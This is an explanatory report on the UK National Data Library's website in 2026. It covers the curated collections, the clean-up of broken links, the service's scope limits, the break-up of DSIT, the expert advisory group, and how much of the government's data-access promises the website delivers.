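The current harvesters are poor at carrying over the dates when a publisher created and last updated a dataset. A user may have to open the file to find out whether it contains this year's readings or data that the publisher stopped updating in 2019. If the publisher moves the file and forgets to change its own catalogue, the library's link breaks too. The team is redesigning the harvesters from scratch and plans to make them check links. It is also rebuilding the search engine so that people can look for data by topic, place, period or file format.

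### Collections and the directory

The website has two parts. The directory is the old data.gov.uk catalogue under a new name. The collections are new pages where the team presents data it has chosen.

| | Collections | Directory |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data | The website's team | The publishers |
| Size in October 2026 | Over 80 pages | Over 46,000 other datasets |
| What a user sees | What the data covers, who publishes it and how to get it, sometimes with a chart | The publisher's own title and description |
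| Most useful for | Browsing a topic | Finding a particular or obscure dataset |

The team introduced the collections in March 2026 with six topics: business and economy, environment, government, land and property, people, and transport. It later added one on early years. Some pages link to several datasets or services, according to the National Data Library's *How we curate data*. Anyone with an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, can comment on pages before they go live.

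The collections cover only a small part of what the directory lists. If we assume, for illustration, that each of the 80 pages leads to five datasets, they would cover 400 of the directory's 46,000 datasets, or less than 1%. The team chose widely used data for these pages, so the collections mostly help people find and understand datasets that were already public. According to Data in government, one question the team still had to answer in March was how curation would work at a larger scale.

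The Government Digital Service wrote in its October roadmap that users find the collections a useful starting point. It had surveyed users before the redesign and done further research six months later to see whether they were more satisfied. The roadmap doesn't include results from either, or figures on how many people use the website.

### Repairing the links

Broken links were by far the biggest problem for users of the old site. Many organisations had closed or merged and taken their websites offline, some commercial hosting companies had shut down, and other publishers had moved their data without updating the links.

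In June 2026, the team ran an automated test on 250,260 links from 51,203 datasets. It found 89,217 possible errors, or 36% of the links. Of these, 45,681 were clear failures, such as a page that no longer existed. The other 43,536 were uncertain, because a website may block automated visits but still work for a person. The team checked doubtful links with a real web browser or by hand, and asked publishers about them. Lanman and Panayotova put the share of broken links before the clean-up at over 30%, compared with the "at least 25%" the team had reported in March.

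By 12 November, the team had removed 60,818 broken links and repaired others, and the share had fallen to about 7%. A screenshot of the team's monitoring tool shows 205,684 working links and 15,564 with errors, which gives the same result:

15,564 ÷ (205,684 + 15,564) ≈ 7%

This is a real improvement, but most of it probably came from deleting links. A small example shows how deletion affects the percentage. A catalogue has 100 links, of which 30 are broken. If the team deletes 25 of the broken ones, 75 links remain and 5 are broken:

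5 ÷ 75 ≈ 7%

Users waste less time, but they have no more data than before because the catalogue still has the same 70 working links. Lanman and Panayotova do not say how many links publishers repaired.

Deletion also has a small drawback. The old site deliberately kept dead links as a historical record, and a researcher who found one at least knew that the data had once existed and whom to ask for it. The team decided it could drop this policy because The National Archives keeps copies of many old government websites.

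The directory seems to have shrunk. The team tested links from 51,203 datasets in June, but by October the government was counting just over 46,000 outside the collections. Removing dead entries probably explains much of the difference. The team has also added a search filter that hides datasets with no links unless the user asks to see them. These include datasets that a publisher has announced but not yet released.

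The 7% figure measures only whether links work. A working link can lead to a table that nobody has updated for years, or to one that contains an unexplained 9999. The Open Data Institute's test of government data in March found many problems that a link checker would miss.

### What is outside the website's scope

GDS listed four things in its October roadmap that are not part of the work "at the moment":

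- It will not host data. If a council's website goes offline, the library has no copy of the air quality readings.
- It will not provide tools for exchanging data, so a health visitor could not use it to send a note to a nursery.
- It will not make departments publish data or follow common standards. Two police forces can go on publishing crime figures that nobody can combine.
- It will not replace specialist services such as legislation.gov.uk or the Met Office's Weather DataHub.

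Most of these limits follow from leaving data with its owners, and some are sensible. For example, the National Archives' editors know far more about amendments to legislation than the website's team could. The decision not to set standards is harder to defend, because inconsistent data was one of the main problems the library was meant to solve.

The website also does less than Ian Murray, then the minister responsible, described in June. He told O'Malley that the library would become an engine that could search datasets and "bring those datasets together". According to the National Data Library contact page, the service still can't combine data from multiple datasets. Someone who wants to compare air quality with hospital admissions has to download both sets of figures and match them without the service's help.

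GDS plans to make APIs easier to find once its current work is nearly complete. Its longer-term aims include finding out which data people want but can't get and exploring how the library could work with other data services.

### A question about access

On 9 October 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many datasets the library had made available to commercial developers and to accredited researchers, who have official approval to work with sensitive government records. He also asked for the median time between a request for access and its approval.

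Stephanie Peacock, a minister at DCMS, answered ten days later. Her reply, on the UK Parliament website, gave totals of over 80 collection pages and over 46,000 other datasets. She said that the library was open to everyone, including researchers and developers, and that most of its data needed no approval and was instantly available. A few datasets need a licence from the publisher, and the library directs users to the publisher's terms. On how long it takes to get a licence, she wrote that "inter-organisational dialogue is not tracked".

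Her answer on timing is fair for most of the website, since anyone can download most of the files without waiting. It would have been useful to know how many datasets need a licence, because only those could be delayed.

She did not really answer the question about numbers. Most of the datasets she counted were probably on data.gov.uk before it became the library, so the total does not show what the programme has added. She also gave no separate figure for records that only accredited researchers can use. The website has none of these, so the figure was apparently zero.

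### The end of DSIT

By the time Spencer asked his question, DSIT, the department that had created the library, no longer existed. Andy Burnham had broken it up soon after becoming prime minister in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced on 22 July where DSIT's work would go. GDS went to DCMS, and science and innovation went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

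GDS has therefore belonged to three departments in just over two years. It was part of the Cabinet Office until July 2024, when the new Labour government moved it to DSIT and merged it with two other digital teams.

The library's immediate management changed less than its department did. A senior staff chart from DCMS (2026) shows the Government Chief Data Officer, whose work now includes the library, in the part of GDS led by Emily Middleton, previously a director-general at DSIT.

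#### The government's reasons

The Cabinet Office argued that technology and innovation are the foundation of industry, culture and public services rather than separate sectors, so they belong in the departments responsible for those areas. It said the enlarged DCMS would reflect the "inseparable nature of culture and technology". According to Computer Weekly, ministers also told members of the House of Lords that AI would have more prominence, with the Prime Minister's Office directly involved and an AI minister in the cabinet.

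Some former ministers agreed. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* quotes Greg Clark, who thought reuniting science with business would help because "government has too many silos". George Freeman, a former science minister at DSIT, thought the department had focused too much on AI and too little on other technologies.

These arguments are about science and AI. The government did not explain why public sector data should be in the same department as sport and the arts. The move may have some practical benefit, because DCMS also sponsors museums such as the V&A, which is taking part in the Creative Content Exchange, and it lists The National Archives among its public bodies.

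#### The warnings

Several people close to the library opposed the change. Matt Clifford, whose *AI Opportunities Action Plan* had given the library its first list of tasks, called it "a big mistake" that would waste senior officials' time. Dom Hallas, co-chair of the library's advisory group, wrote a letter against it with the head of the trade body techUK, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders*. In the Lords, one peer called the reorganisation a "phenomenal waste of time", which City AM used as the headline of *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*.

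One objection is the cost of moving. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government noted that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she wrote that DSIT had only just recovered from taking on GDS and that the staff would now have to start again.

In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) had already found that the government had no clear plan for achieving its digital ambitions. The committee also said that changing priorities and delays from the 2024 move had "hamstrung delivery" (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, feared that DSIT's former work would overload departments that lacked the capacity for it. Two weeks after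 the announcement, MPs still did not know where DSIT's civil servants would go (Times Higher Education, 2026, *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*).

Another objection is that the new structure separates AI from data. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for getting the civil service to use AI, but GDS, which includes the government's AI incubator, is in DCMS. The DCMS chart also shows the Government Chief AI Officer in GDS. An official who wants to prepare a dataset for an AI tool may have to deal with two departments. Dunlop thought the split would make coordination harder.

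O'Malley argued that the library's team needs the power to make other departments open up their data, and used GDS as an example. GDS transformed government websites in the early 2010s partly because David Cameron, then prime minister, had let it approve or reject any department's digital spending. The library's team had no such power in DSIT, and DCMS has no obvious influence over the tax authority or the Department for Work and Pensions. The committee thought the Cabinet Office would have been a better home for GDS than DSIT, although it considered another move unrealistic. But Dunlop pointed out that GDS had also struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office, so its location can't fully explain the difficulty.

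It is hard to tell how much the break-up has delayed the library. The team published its new roadmap in October and continued to repair links through the autumn. The programme's larger documents are late. The break-up may have added to the delay, but some of them, such as the strategic data roadmap, were already late before July.

### The Expert Advisory Group

DSIT set up the National Data Library Expert Advisory Group in September 2025 to "support and challenge" its plans. Members joined for 12 months. They could review proposals, share lessons from earlier projects and point out legal problems, but the group could not make decisions.

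Hallas chaired it with Aimee Smith, the Government Chief Data Officer. The other ten members listed on the government's page were:

| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Rachel Coldicutt | Ethics and social effects of technology |
| Sharada Nia Davidson | Economics, University of Strathclyde |
| David Ford | Population data science, Swansea University |
| Ben Goldacre | Applied data science, University of Oxford |
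| Paul Maltby | Public services, Faculty (an AI company) |
| Karen Meechan | ScotlandIS, the trade body for Scotland's technology sector |
| Elizabeth Scott | Turing Innovation Catalyst Manchester, which supports the local AI sector |
| Cathie Sudlow | Neurology and health data, University of Edinburgh |
| Jamie Vicary | Computer science, University of Cambridge |
| Stian Westlake | Economic and Social Research Council |

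Ford, Goldacre and Sudlow are experts in research that uses health or other personal records, and Westlake's council funds such research. Sudlow had written a review of the country's health data for the government. Their expertise would have been valuable for a library that gave researchers secure access to sensitive data. It was less relevant to the catalogue that opened in June, although the group also advised on the wider programme.

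The group ended in September 2026, when its members' terms were due for review. The government said the library would keep consulting outside advisers and departments' chief data officers, but did not name the advisers. The group's page links to its terms of reference but not to any minutes or advice, so outsiders can't tell whether the members supported such a limited first version.

### Is a better catalogue enough?

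The website delivers only part of what the minister Feryal Clark and Labour's manifesto described. In an answer published on Parallel Parliament in April 2025, Clark said the library would provide "simple, secure and ethical access" to important public data, including for frontier AI companies, and make datasets easier to find and connect. The manifesto had promised to bring existing research programmes together.

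| Promise | The website in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make public data easier to find | Partly delivered, with new collections and fewer broken links |
| Give researchers and businesses secure access to important data | Open data only |
| Help people connect different datasets | Users have to combine the data themselves |
| Bring existing research programmes together | Not part of the website |

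#### The case that the library has fallen short

Critics see the website as mostly what data.gov.uk was already supposed to be. O'Malley described the new version as "pretty much the same thing", with datasets grouped by theme. He thought the programme's £100 million implied something more ambitious. Someone had told him about a year earlier that the team was hiring very talented people but lacked "strategic direction", which might explain why it began with the website.

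Researchers who use sensitive data have the most reason to be disappointed. When DSIT announced the test projects in January, DARE UK still hoped for "a long-term national capability" to support their work. The Tony Blair Institute had wanted a secure route to linked data, but a catalogue of public files provides neither of these.

The official description of the library has also become narrower. In January, DSIT presented it as a programme that included projects on energy bills and social care. In October, Peacock described it as "a transformation of the UK government open data portal", a goal the library could meet without linking any records.

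#### The case for starting small

The government argues that it had to repair what it already had. Murray called data.gov.uk "a bit of a mess" and wanted the repairs to come first. Around a third of the links were broken, so that was a reasonable place to start. O'Malley also thought the new focus was useful, though he had doubts about its scope.

Keeping personal records off the website avoids the single store of everyone's data that worried many of the people Ipsos interviewed. It also makes sense to build a public catalogue separately from a system for sharing medical notes, because the two need very different security and legal arrangements.

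A modest service also avoids the optimistic projections and hype that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised in the government's digital plans. The website is already in use, and anyone can check whether its links work.

In June, Murray told O'Malley that in a "utopian world" the library would also bring together people's personal data for their own benefit, help professionals target their services and help ministers make policy. The test projects and the work on shared reference numbers could contribute to these aims even if neither appears on the website.

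The critics are right about the current website, which does not provide the secure access or the connections that Clark promised. The government's case depends on what it adds later, but it has committed to little so far, and GDS has set no date for going beyond open data.

### The Health Data Research Service

Researchers who need sensitive health data are supposed to get a different service, the Health Data Research Service. It will offer a "secure single access point" to regional and national health datasets, according to DSIT's plans as reported by Computer Weekly. A researcher who needs records from several NHS bodies may currently have to apply to each one, but a single access point might reduce this to one application.

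The government planned for the service to begin delivery by the end of December 2026 and to be fully operational by December 2030. "Begin delivery" could mean that the first researchers will be able to analyse data, or only that staff will have started to set up the service. As of early December, the government does not appear to have announced that delivery has begun.

The service could receive several times the library's funding, but it covers only health. A researcher studying whether free school meals reduce hospital admissions would also need education records, which they would have to get by another route, such as ADR UK.
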